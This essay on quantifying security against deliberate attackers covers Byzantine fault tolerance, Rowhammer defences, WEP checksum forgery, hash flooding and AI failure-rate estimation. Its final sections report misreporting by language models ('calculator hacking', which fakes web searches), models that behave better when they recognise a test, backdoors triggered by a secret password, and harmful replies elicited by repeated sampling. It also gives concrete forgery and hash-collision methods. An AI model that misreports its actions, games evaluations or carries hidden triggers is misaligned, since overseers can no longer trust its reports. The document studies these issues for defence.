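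Running a different program on each machine helps to the extent that an attack on one doesn't work on the others. In the earlier example of two diverse protection channels, each failed on one demand in 1,000 and both failed together on one in 10,000. Suppose an attacker has copies of both programs and tries one random demand per second. On average, he needs about 17 minutes to find a demand that defeats a single channel and just under three hours to find one that defeats both. If he can tell which demands are hard, he needs about 100 tries to defeat both, because each channel fails on one hard demand in ten and both fail together on one in 100.

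If the two programs never failed on the same input, an attacker searching for an input that defeats both would never find one. This protects a system in which both programs always receive the same input. It protects less when an attacker can reach the machines separately, because he can break into one, keep control of it and then start on the next. If each break-in takes him a month, two take two months. His effort therefore only adds up across machines, whereas the probabilities of independent accidents multiply.

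### Byzantine fault tolerance

Simple voting also relies on a faulty machine sending the same answer to every other machine. An attacker who controls a machine may have it send different answers to different machines so that they reach different results. A system with Byzantine fault tolerance works correctly even if a limited number of its parts behave arbitrarily.

If machines can't sign their messages, it takes at least 3f + 1 of them to reach agreement when f are faulty. Three machines are therefore too few to tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose machine A tells B to open a valve, and C tells B that A said to close it. Either A sent them different orders or C is misreporting what A said, and B can't tell which.

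Gaertner (2003), in *Byzantine Failures and Security*, warns against treating the Byzantine fault model as equivalent to security, although it seems well suited to attackers because it lets faulty parts do anything. Gaertner explains that it was originally a model of severe hardware faults in aircraft control systems. Byzantine fault tolerance doesn't protect secrecy, so a system with secrets needs other protection for them. The probability that the limit on faulty parts holds in practice, which Gaertner calls the assumption coverage, is also hard to calculate.

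As an example with invented figures, suppose each machine has a 0.1% chance per year of being taken over by an intruder, independently of the others. Because the machines all run the same software, there is also a 1% chance per year that someone finds an exploit that works on all of them.

| Machines | Faulty machines tolerated | Chance that independent break-ins exceed the limit | Chance of an exploit that works on all | Chance that independent break-ins expose at least one machine's data |
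|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 in a million | 1% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 2 | 35 in a billion | 1% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.2 in a billion | 1% | 1.0% |

Going from four machines to ten makes it nearly 30,000 times less likely that independent break-ins defeat the system, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the shared exploit, which was already much larger. If every machine holds a copy of the same secret, the extra machines also make a leak through an independent break-in two and a half times as likely. Including leaks through the shared exploit, the total chance of a leak rises from about 1.4% to 2.0%.

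McDermott and colleagues argue that Byzantine faults accurately model gremlins but not hard intruders, because an intruder's effects on different components are statistically dependent. The model allows faulty machines to cooperate, so it covers a coordinated attack on a few of them. But an intruder who can break into one machine may well be able to break into more of them than the design allows.

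Gaertner proposes a method for estimating how reliable a Byzantine-tolerant system is against attackers of different strengths. Any such estimate must assume something about what the attacker can do. Four machines running four different programs may survive for a year against an attacker who needs that long to develop each exploit, but they will fail at once against one who already has two exploits.

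## Where probability still matters in security

Gaertner's method for judging Byzantine-tolerant systems deals with attackers but still gives probabilities. Natural fault rates are a poor guide to attacks, and Ladkin thinks engineers should drop probability when the question is whether someone will use an exploit. Littlewood and colleagues want to keep probability but measure the attacker's effort instead of time.

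### Ladkin's objection

Electrical engineering standards define risk as a combination of probability and severity. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin calls this definition misplaced for security, because whether someone uses an exploit depends on their motives. He imagines an exploiter who has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to do some damage somewhere. No engineering method can estimate how likely that is. Motives can also change from week to week while the system stays the same.

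He proposes rating what is possible instead. An assessor records which barriers remain between an attacker and the harm, on a scale much like the five levels described earlier. The assessor also notes how severe the harm would be and whether a person has to trigger it. In the example of the residual-current device, cutting its link to the smart meter would restore a barrier. The assessor can record that without guessing who might want to attack the building.

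This works less well when the protection depends on chance. Suppose one lock has a four-digit code and another has a 20-digit code. Both have the same well-known exploit, guessing the code, and anyone who can reach the keypad can try it. The two locks have the same barriers, although guessing is feasible with one and hopeless with the other. Ladkin does suggest classifying exploits by how hard they are to carry out, but for these locks the probability of guessing the code determines that difficulty.

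### Effort in place of time

Littlewood and colleagues agree that calendar time is the wrong measure for deliberate attacks. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however weak it is. They measure the attacker's effort instead, including working time, money, skill and any practice on a different system. Some attacks, such as bribery, take hardly any time, and whether a bribe succeeds depends on its size.

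Let E be the effort an attacker needs for the next breach. It is a random variable, and the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e)

or the probability that the system is still unbreached after the attacker has spent effort e. As an invented example, suppose that R(e) = 2^(−e/100), with e in days of skilled work. The system then has an even chance of resisting 100 days of attack, a 93% chance of resisting ten days, and a one-in-eight chance of resisting 300.

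The owner can't work out the chance of a breach next year from the function alone. He would also need to know how many days attackers will spend on his system. Littlewood and colleagues leave this out, partly because such data are hard to get and partly because they think of security as the system's ability to resist a given effort.

This removes much of the disagreement. A quarrel with a lover may change how much effort someone puts into an attack, but it doesn't change what ten days of skilled work can achieve. Ladkin is right that engineers can't calculate who will attack, but they may still be able to say how likely an attack is to succeed once it has started.

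The probability that an attack succeeds also depends on what the person estimating it knows. The owner may know exactly which attacks would work, but only the attacker knows which ones she will try. Suppose the owner's four-digit code is 7294, and a thief who doesn't know it plans to try all 366 dates in the year. She thinks one person in five uses a birthday, so she gives herself a 20% chance. The owner expects 366 random guesses and puts her chance at 3.7%. Both estimates are reasonable given what each person knows, but anyone who knew both the code and the plan would put the chance at zero.

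Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat these probabilities as degrees of belief. They suggest that a system's owner could check his beliefs during a security test by comparing the breaches he noticed with those that happened. If he was too optimistic in the test, he is probably too optimistic about the system in use.

### How the chance changes as effort grows

The chance of a breach per further unit of effort, given that the system has resisted so far, is

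h(e) = f(e) / R(e)

where f is the probability density of E. Reliability engineers call the equivalent quantity for failures the hazard rate. For software that fails at random, it is often roughly constant, which makes the time to the next failure exponentially distributed.

The hazard rate falls if an attacker tries her most promising ideas first, because the ideas she has left are worse, and it rises if she learns from her failures. Littlewood and colleagues thought these tendencies might roughly cancel, but said that only experiments could settle the question. They also pointed out that R(e) might never reach zero, since a system may have no weakness that an attacker could find with any amount of effort.

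Littlewood and colleagues doubted the simplest model, in which only total effort matters and a thousand attackers who spend a day each are as dangerous as one who spends a thousand days. If the thousand all begin with the same well-known tricks, they duplicate most of their work, while the single attacker has time to find something new.

### What the intrusion experiments measured

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot, which Littlewood helped to design, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Researchers invited students to break into a working computer system to find out whether attackers' effort could be measured. The target was a network of 22 Unix workstations and a file server that other people went on using as normal. The students were in their final year and had ordinary user accounts and a strong interest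 in computers. They were supposed to report their plans, working time and results for every attack.

Over seven weeks, 13 students sent in 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. Nine students restarted a workstation in a mode that gave them full control of it, and seven of them went on to take over the file server. The system's owner hardly noticed, and the only action he definitely took in response to an attacker was to change back a password that one of them had altered.

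The researchers could count the attacks and describe the methods, but they couldn't express effort as a single number. In one attack, a password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on all 22 workstations and found seven passwords. The effort could be measured as 24 hours, 528 machine-hours, or the presumably much shorter time the student spent setting it up. None of these includes the work of writing and publishing the program. Prior knowledge was just as hard to measure. Most of those who restarted a workstation already knew how, but one had to search the manuals and took much longer.

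The reports were also unreliable. Some students recorded only their time at the keyboard and left out planning, and many filled in the forms late. They disagreed about what counted as a breach, and some counted only full control of the server. Several seemed disappointed that full control was so easy to get, and stopped once they had it. The students risked no punishment and weren't allowed to do damage, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how real attackers weigh risks and rewards.

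The group's later work was more encouraging. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to suggest that attackers first learn about the system, then try standard attacks, and finally have to invent new ones. Breaches were unlikely in the learning and inventive phases but much more likely in the standard phase, when the times between them were exponentially distributed, as they would be if the hazard rate were constant. Ordinary reliability methods might therefore work for that phase. But an owner who fixes every weakness that standard attacks exploit is left with the inventive phase, for which the data are least informative.

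In *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen avoid modelling attackers directly. They argue that a simple random time can't easily describe an attack, because attackers plan and reason strategically. Instead, they model how the system behaves, whatever causes it to fail. One example is an access-control unit that may contain a Trojan horse, a hidden malicious function. Clean and tampered units each fail at a constant rate, but the rate is higher for tampered ones. If nobody knows which kind a unit is, its estimated failure rate falls the longer it survives, because a unit that has lasted for years is probably clean.

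In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (2005), McQueen, Boyer and colleagues went back to measuring security by time. They used a system's known vulnerabilities to estimate how long an attacker of a given skill would need to compromise it. They then compared the estimates for an industrial control system before and after security improvements. Such models can rank two designs, but it is hard to know whether their numbers are right. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed methods published between 1981 and 2008 and found the validity of most of them "strikingly unclear".

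### When many attempts wear down a small chance

R(e) is mostly theoretical for a whole system, then, and nobody has measured it convincingly. It can be quite precise for a single mechanism if the defender builds randomness into the design.

The earlier calculation with a 1% chance per attempt is the simplest case. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

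1 − (1 − p)^k

Measured in attempts, the security function is R(k) = (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and k is the number of attempts. This is the same exponential curve as before, in steps. If p is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within 500. While k × p is well below 1, the attacker's chance is roughly k × p, so whether p is small enough depends on k. Even if p is one in a billion, an attacker who can make a million attempts a second has an even chance of success in under 12 minutes.

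The formula is misleading when p is an average over attempts with different chances of success. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) made 1,223 attempts to break into computers with ready-made exploits, which they selected by scanning for vulnerabilities. Eight attempts (0.65%) succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 0.65% chance, a novice who made a thousand would succeed at least once with probability 99.9%. But all eight successes used the same exploit, and a novice without it would probably have failed all thousand times.

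A defender can make p nearly the same for every attempt by making the random choice himself and keeping it secret until knowing it no longer helps the attacker. How often he chooses also matters. Suppose an attacker has to guess a number from 1 to 100. If the defender picks a new number after each guess, the attacker has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 100 guesses. If the number stays the same, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess, like the password guesser described earlier, and is certain to find it within 100 guesses. The difference is unimportant when a secret has an astronomical number of possible values, because the attacker can rule out only a negligible share of them.

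### Refreshing memory rows at random

Kim and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind against Rowhammer, called PARA (probabilistic adjacent row activation). Each time the memory controller closes a row, it refreshes one of the two neighbouring rows with a small probability p, and is equally likely to pick either. Each neighbour therefore has a chance of p/2. If it takes N openings to flip a bit, the attacker succeeds only when a neighbour goes through all N without a refresh. The probability of this is

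(1 − p/2)^N

For p = 0.001 and N = 100,000, this probability is 1.9 × 10⁻²². None of the team's modules had a bit flip with fewer than 139,000 openings. An attacker who made one run of 100,000 openings in every 64-millisecond refresh period for a year would have a 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of causing an error. By comparison, more than 1% of hard disks fail in a year. For a chip that needed only 50,000 openings to flip a bit, the attacker's yearly chance would be 0.68%.

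But an attacker doesn't have to stop after one run. If he hammers without pause, every random refresh of the neighbour starts a new run, which gives him roughly 550 runs per refresh period at one opening every 55 nanoseconds. His chance of succeeding within a year is about one in 20 billion with N = 100,000, but with N = 50,000 he could expect to succeed about four times a year.

Newer chips need far fewer openings than that. For large N, the formula is close to e^(−pN/2), so if N falls tenfold, p must rise tenfold to give the same protection per run. The table applies the formula to the thresholds that Lin and colleagues cite for later memory.

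| Openings needed to flip a bit | Attacker's chance per run if p = 0.001 | p needed to bring the chance back to 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (DDR4) | 0.7% | 0.010 |
| 4,800 (LPDDR4) | 9% | 0.021 |

With the original p, an attacker hammering at the same speed would flip a bit in the DDR4 chip after about 16 milliseconds on average. With the higher p, the attack would again fail, but the computer would spend more time on refreshes. Kim and colleagues simulated p = 0.005, which allowed for rows with up to ten neighbours, and found that it slowed 29 test programs by 0.2% on average and the worst one by 0.75%. If the slowdown grows in proportion to p, allowing for ten neighbours at the LPDDR4 threshold would slow programs by about 4% on average and 15% in the worst case.

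PARA is strong because the attacker can't predict the next refresh. The in-chip defences that Phoenix and GPUThor defeated followed a pattern, which the attackers learned. PARA has no such pattern, and it doesn't keep a list of suspicious rows that an attacker could overfill. But if the controller used a poor random number generator and the attacker could predict its output, the attacker could time the hammering in the same way.

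The formula also holds only if the controller refreshes the right rows. Manufacturers replace faulty rows with spares elsewhere in the chip, and they don't always disclose where. If the controller lacks the true locations of a row's neighbours, it never refreshes them, and the attacker succeeds at his first attempt whatever the value of p. Kim and colleagues therefore urged manufacturers to store this information on each memory module.

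### Checksums and keyed codes

A cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, is a short checksum that a sender adds to a message so that the receiver can detect damage. The common 32-bit version misses about one random change in 4.3 billion. WEP, the first security standard for Wi-Fi networks, used it to detect tampering as well. The sender encrypted the message and its CRC together by flipping each bit that lined up with a one in a secret stream of bits.

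This arrangement detects accidental errors but not deliberate changes. Flipping a given set of message bits always flips the same set of checksum bits in a CRC, whatever the message contains. Flipping a bit of the encrypted packet also flips the same bit of the decrypted packet. An attacker can therefore alter the message and work out which checksum bits to flip to match, without knowing the key or the rest of the message.

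For example, with one standard 3-bit CRC, the message 1101 has the checksum 001, so the sender starts with 1101001. If the secret stream is 0110101, the encrypted packet is 1011100. The attacker wants to flip the second bit of the message. For this CRC, that always flips all three bits of the checksum, so he flips the second, fifth, sixth and seventh bits of the packet and gets 1111011. The receiver decrypts this to 1001110. The correct checksum for 1001 is 110, so the receiver accepts the altered message.

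Random damage would pass a 3-bit CRC about one time in eight, and a 32-bit CRC about once in 4.3 billion. The attacker's forgery passes both every time, so a longer CRC would catch more accidental damage but wouldn't help against forgery.

A message authentication code, or MAC, also adds a short tag to the message, but the tag depends on a secret key in a way that outsiders can't predict. An attacker who changes the message has to guess the new tag. With a good 32-bit MAC, his chance per guess is one in 4.3 billion, the same as the chance that the CRC misses a random change. Unlike the CRC's figure, this one holds against an attacker, because the randomness comes from a key he doesn't know.

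How long an adversary needs to guess a valid tag depends on the tag's length and how fast he can guess. At 1,000 guesses a second, he could try every 32-bit tag for one message in 50 days. At a billion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit tag would take him about 10²² years.

A defender who can't use a long tag can limit the guesses instead. The first replacement for WEP had to run on existing equipment, and its designers aimed for a MAC that an attacker could forge about once in a million attempts. So a network shut down for a minute if it received two bad tags within a minute. At roughly one guess a minute, a forgery would take about two years on average. But an attacker could send bad tags on purpose to keep the network down.

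A MAC doesn't stop an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again, since the old tag is still correct. Protocols prevent this by numbering the messages and including each number in the calculation of the tag. WEP also used a secret key, to encrypt its checksum. But the key didn't affect how the checksum changed with the message, so an attacker could alter a message and correct the checksum without knowing the key.

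### Secretly seeded hashing

Many programs keep data in a hash table. A hash function turns each entry's name into a number, which determines which of many lists, or buckets, holds the entry. When the entries spread out evenly, each bucket holds only a few and the program finds any of them quickly. If thousands land in the same bucket, the program has to search through them one by one.

Accidental pile-ups of that size practically never happen, but they are easy to arrange if the function is public. Java's standard hash for text starts at zero. For each character, it multiplies the result so far by 31 and adds the character's code. The codes for "A", "B" and "a" are 65, 66 and 97, so

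"Aa" gives 65 × 31 + 97 = 2,112 and "BB" gives 66 × 31 + 66 = 2,112

All strings of the same length made from these two pairs have the same hash. Seventeen pairs in a row give 2¹⁷ = 131,072 different strings of 34 characters. An attacker could send them all to a web server as form field names in a single request, with about 4.5 megabytes of text. If the server compares each new name with all those already in the bucket, it makes about 8.6 billion comparisons, which can keep it busy for a long time.

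The usual defence is for the program to generate a secret random seed when it starts and use it to select a hash function from a large family. In a suitable family, any two different names fall into the same one of m buckets with a probability of at most 1/m, even if an attacker chose the names, provided that he didn't know the seed. With 131,072 names and as many buckets, the expected number of comparisons between colliding names is at most about 65,500, instead of 8.6 billion.

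A secret seed helps only if it changes which strings collide. Suppose a programmer keeps Java's formula but starts from a secret number s instead of zero. "Aa" and "BB" both give s × 31² + 2,112, so they still collide for every s, and an attacker can exploit this without knowing any hash value. Languages such as Python and Rust avoid this by using SipHash, a keyed function designed to make collisions unpredictable.

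Even with a good function, the seed can leak. An attacker who can measure small differences in response time may learn which names share a bucket, and he can then collect more of them. Restarting the program with a new seed makes the names he has collected useless. Newer versions of Java use a defence that doesn't depend on a secret. When a bucket gets too full, they rearrange it as a balanced tree, which needs only about 17 comparisons to find one name among 131,072.

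### Success per unit of effort

Probability therefore still matters when an adversary can choose the faults, but the relevant probability is the attacker's chance of success per unit of effort, not the natural frequency of a fault. A random error had a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing WEP's checksum, while an attacker could alter a message and be certain that it would pass. With a 32-bit MAC, the chance is one in 4.3 billion for both random errors and an attacker's guesses, so an engineer can calculate how many guesses to allow.

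Natural fault rates still matter for accidents. They are also one factor in attacks by people who can only wait for faults to occur, such as the eavesdroppers who collected faulty RSA signatures.

An attack's chance of success per unit of effort can change quickly when it depends on what attackers know, as it did when GPUThor improved on the older way of hammering the A6000. A random 128-bit tag doesn't get easier to guess with practice, unless someone finds a weakness in the code or steals the key.

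## What a failure rate on ordinary inputs says about an AI system

AI developers also measure failure rates, and a low rate is as hard to interpret for an AI system as for a memory chip. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes text in reply to an input called a prompt. Companies usually publish a new model's test results in a document called a system card. Some results come from deliberate attempts to make the model fail. Others come from ordinary inputs, which may be real conversations, harmless test questions, or prompts that another model wrote in place of a user.

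### Whose inputs, and who judges the replies

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI uses real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. The researchers remove identifying details from a conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking checks real replies in the same way to show how accurate the forecast was.

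The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data. It excluded business accounts, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and requests made through OpenAI's API. The rates therefore don't cover attackers who use the API.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The biggest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated software and the real software. Changes in what users asked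 would have caused errors of no more than about a factor of 2.5. A measured rate can therefore be badly wrong even when the inputs hardly change.

On harmless test questions, the usual failure is a refusal to answer. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports one of the lowest refusal rates on benign requests among recent models. This rate is useful to ordinary customers, but it doesn't show whether someone else can get the model to help with a crime. Reducing refusals can also conflict with preventing misuse. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against cyberattacks and accepted that its filters would still block some harmless uses.

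Computer-written prompts are easy to produce in large numbers. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, which describes an automatic monitor that checked replies to 100,000 such prompts for deception and flagged 0.17% of them. The paper also cites the 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a rate of 0.0% and reports no attempts by the model to get around an automatic review. Readers need the number of samples to interpret that rate.

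Models can also often recognize a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own conversations into real ones and tests. It classified as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of those in each of six groups of traditional tests. A memory cell leaks charge at the same speed whether or not an engineer is measuring it, but a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will have a misleadingly low failure rate.

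### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each input, and a developer tests n independent inputs. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. If the developer sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

3/n

A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The last column of the table multiplies the bound by a billion requests a day.

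| Samples without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 |

People send language models billions of queries a day, according to Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, so a billion requests is a realistic number. But multiplying a failure rate by the number of requests gives only a first approximation of the number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same calculation and warns that it doesn't model adversaries.

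A sample in which two models both make no mistakes can also hide a difference in their failure rates. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a small model to write safer code for comparing secret tokens. In 2,000 attempts, both the original and the retrained model typically made no mistakes, which showed only that each failed less than 0.15% of the time. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that the training had helped.

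The 3/n bound requires independent samples. A million replies might come from 10,000 prompts with 100 replies each. If failures depend mostly on the prompt, the developer has effectively tested only 10,000 cases, and the bound is closer to 3 in 10,000. And if the judge overlooks half of all failures, a sample with no reported failures supports a bound of only 6/n.

Even a perfect bound on the failure rate holds only for the distribution of inputs the developer sampled (the test's operational profile). A million tests without a failure are compatible with the existence of a prompt that always makes the model fail, provided ordinary users send such prompts less often than about three times in a million. An attacker who knows the prompt can send it as often as he likes.

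OpenAI says that the simulation in its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a supplement to adversarial testing rather than a replacement for it.

### Failing inputs as faults

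For a language model, the failure region F is the set of prompts that can produce a harmful reply. The model's output is partly random, so a prompt in F may produce a harmful reply only some of the time. Otherwise, the six premises apply much as they do to other systems.

The first premise, that harmful faults exist, has experimental support. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small, freely available models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers let it choose at random and made each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the safety training.

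Another model judged these replies. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one of the 10,000 replies to about 63% of the requests. But the same judge flagged replies from a model called Olmo-3-7B for only 17.9% of the requests, which would be very unlikely if it made mistakes that often. Most of Llama's failures are therefore probably real, unless its harmless replies were harder to judge than Olmo's.

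An attacker needs no special access to make a language model fail. Govindavajhala and Appel had to open a computer and heat its memory, and a Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the victim's machine. Someone attacking a language model only has to type, which is how the product is meant to be used. They can also choose when to do it and try again.

A working prompt is also easier to reuse than a Rowhammer flip. Each memory module has different vulnerable cells, so an attacker has to search every module. Copies of a language model all have the same weights, so a prompt that works for one customer will often work for the others, just as one exploit worked on all the machines in the earlier example that ran the same software.

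A prompt that causes a failure in one product doesn't always cause it in another built on the same model, because companies add their own instructions, which can change the reply. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Shared weights also help the defender, who can retrain the model or add a filter for every customer at once.

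Whether one success is enough for an attacker depends on the kind of failure. One is enough if the model gives him instructions for making a poison, because he can copy them as often as he likes, as he could a leaked key. Calculator hacking harms only the user who asked the question, so an attacker who causes it in his own conversation gains nothing. For that kind of failure, the rate in ordinary use remains a good measure of the harm, unless attackers can get their text into other people's conversations, for example through a web page that the model reads.

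### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger sample

Developers want to know about failures that are too rare to appear in their tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt can be dangerous even if it hasn't yet produced such a reply. They measure this probability for a few hundred prompts and use the results to try to predict the highest one among many thousands.

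Let w(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for large n

−log w(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

Suppose that w is 10⁻⁶ for one prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁵ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, and according to the formula, it shrinks by the same factor, five sixths, each time n grows tenfold. The next exponents are about 4.2 and 3.5, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about once in 3,000 attempts. The developer can make this forecast even if no prompt failed during the test, as long as the probabilities can be calculated directly from the model.

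The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with another model writing 100,000 requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, so the results are weaker evidence about the many other ways a model could give the same information.

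This is evidence that a sample of ordinary size can reveal something about much rarer failures. But the formula, which predicts how bad the worst prompt will be, assumes that the 90,000 prompts come from the same source as the 900. Jones and colleagues did not study adversaries who adjust their prompts in response to the model, and they note that real adversaries may do so.

Ten prompts are also a small basis for a forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) presents a way to train AI agents so that a small set of tasks better predicts their worst result in use.

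### Making failures common in order to count them

Other methods make a rare failure common, count it, and correct for the change. The best-known is importance sampling. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million samples. A researcher changes the way she samples so that every failing case comes up 100,000 times as often, and then finds 100 failures among 1,000 samples. She counts each as 1/100,000 of a failure, which gives

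100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000 = 1 in a million

Ordinary sampling would have needed about 100 million samples to find as many failures.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often very small models would predict a particular next word when given randomly chosen words. To get the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolated from the model's internal values.

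That ranking depended on a correction. The importance-sampling methods often found no failing input and returned an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula they had fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer wouldn't know those probabilities, and they scored the methods on the same test without the adjustment.

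Parulekar and Liu's own method divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. If one in ten of the remaining cases passes each stage, nine stages lead to an event with a probability of one in a billion, and the researcher never has to wait for anything rarer than one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat all the others on two of the three models and tied with the best on the third. When underestimates counted as much worse, an older method won because it usually overestimated. All three models had at most four layers, far fewer than a commercial model. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are not safety certificates.

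Work on larger models has produced more practical results. Angell and colleagues alter the numbers inside a model to make it less safe, collect its replies, and use importance sampling to correct for the alteration. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

Reichherzer and colleagues, who studied the code for comparing secret tokens, make failures common by reversing a model's safety training. Their method compares the probabilities that the trained and untrained models give to each next word. It then samples from artificial models along a scale α, where −1 is the trained model, 0 is the untrained one, and higher values go further in the unsafe direction. If the logarithm of the failure rate P changes along a straight line with slope s, then

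P(−1) = P(α) × e^(−s(α + 1))

In their example, about 12% of replies (124 of 1,024) failed at α = 4.5. With an invented slope of 1.7, the trained model would fail about once in 95,000 replies. A slope of 1.5 would triple that rate. Even so, 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method requires both versions of the model and the probabilities of every possible next word, which outside testers of a commercial model usually don't have.

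These methods estimate the probability of a failure under stated conditions, not how hard it would be for an attacker to find one. Wu and Hilton illustrate the difference with a model that returns the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that behaves as if it were random. The probability of any particular output is easy to estimate, at one in 2²⁵⁶, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces that output.

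Now suppose a dishonest programmer has trained a model to misbehave whenever the prompt contains a secret 256-bit password. A random 256-bit string triggers the failure with the same probability as before, but the programmer can trigger it every time. A perfect estimate of the failure rate wouldn't distinguish this model from one whose failing inputs nobody can find.

### When the average does limit the worst case

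The best argument for using average failure rates to assess a system that faces an adversary comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed very slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connects such images with ordinary errors. If a classifier makes mistakes when random noise disturbs an image, a small, carefully chosen change should also cause a mistake.

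The connection rests on a theorem about Gaussian noise, in which each value in the image changes by a random amount with standard deviation σ. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction μ of the noisy images, then at least half of them lie within a distance

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an image it gets wrong. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. For the original image without noise, the formula is an approximation, which is exact if the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat.

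A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With σ = 0.1, random noise typically moves the image a distance of about 39. If the classifier is wrong on 1% of noisy images, d is 0.23, about 170 times less. The difference is so large because an attacker can put the whole change in the one direction that matters, while random noise is spread mostly over other directions.

| Error rate in noise | Distance d | Typical size of the noise compared with d |
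|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 170 times |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 82 times |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 65 times |

The average rate gives some information about the worst case here, but most of it is unfavorable to the defender. Making random errors ten million times rarer moves the limit only 2.6 times as far away. In an experiment with CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, classifiers trained on noisy images still misclassified many noisy versions of most test images.

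A later technique called randomized smoothing uses the same mathematics as a defense. The defender adds fresh noise to each of many copies of an incoming image and takes the classifier's most common answer. If that answer's true share is 99% with σ = 0.1, no change smaller than 0.23 can make another answer more common. A clean sample is useful evidence here. If a million noisy copies all produce the same answer, the 3/n bound puts the share of other answers below three in a million, which guarantees the result against any change smaller than about 0.45.

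This works because the defender adds the noise after the attacker has chosen the image, much as PARA picks the next memory row at random. But the guarantee covers only small changes in pixel values, so it doesn't apply if the attacker rotates the image, sticks a label on the object, or sends a different image.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models. Text consists of separate words, so nobody can add a little Gaussian noise to a sentence. Closeness between prompts is also hard to define, since replacing one word may change nothing or reverse the meaning. The rewording experiments by Angell and colleagues are a rough counterpart, and they suggest that a low failure probability for one prompt is weak evidence of a low failure probability for prompts that mean nearly the same thing.

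## How AI failure rates change when someone searches for failures

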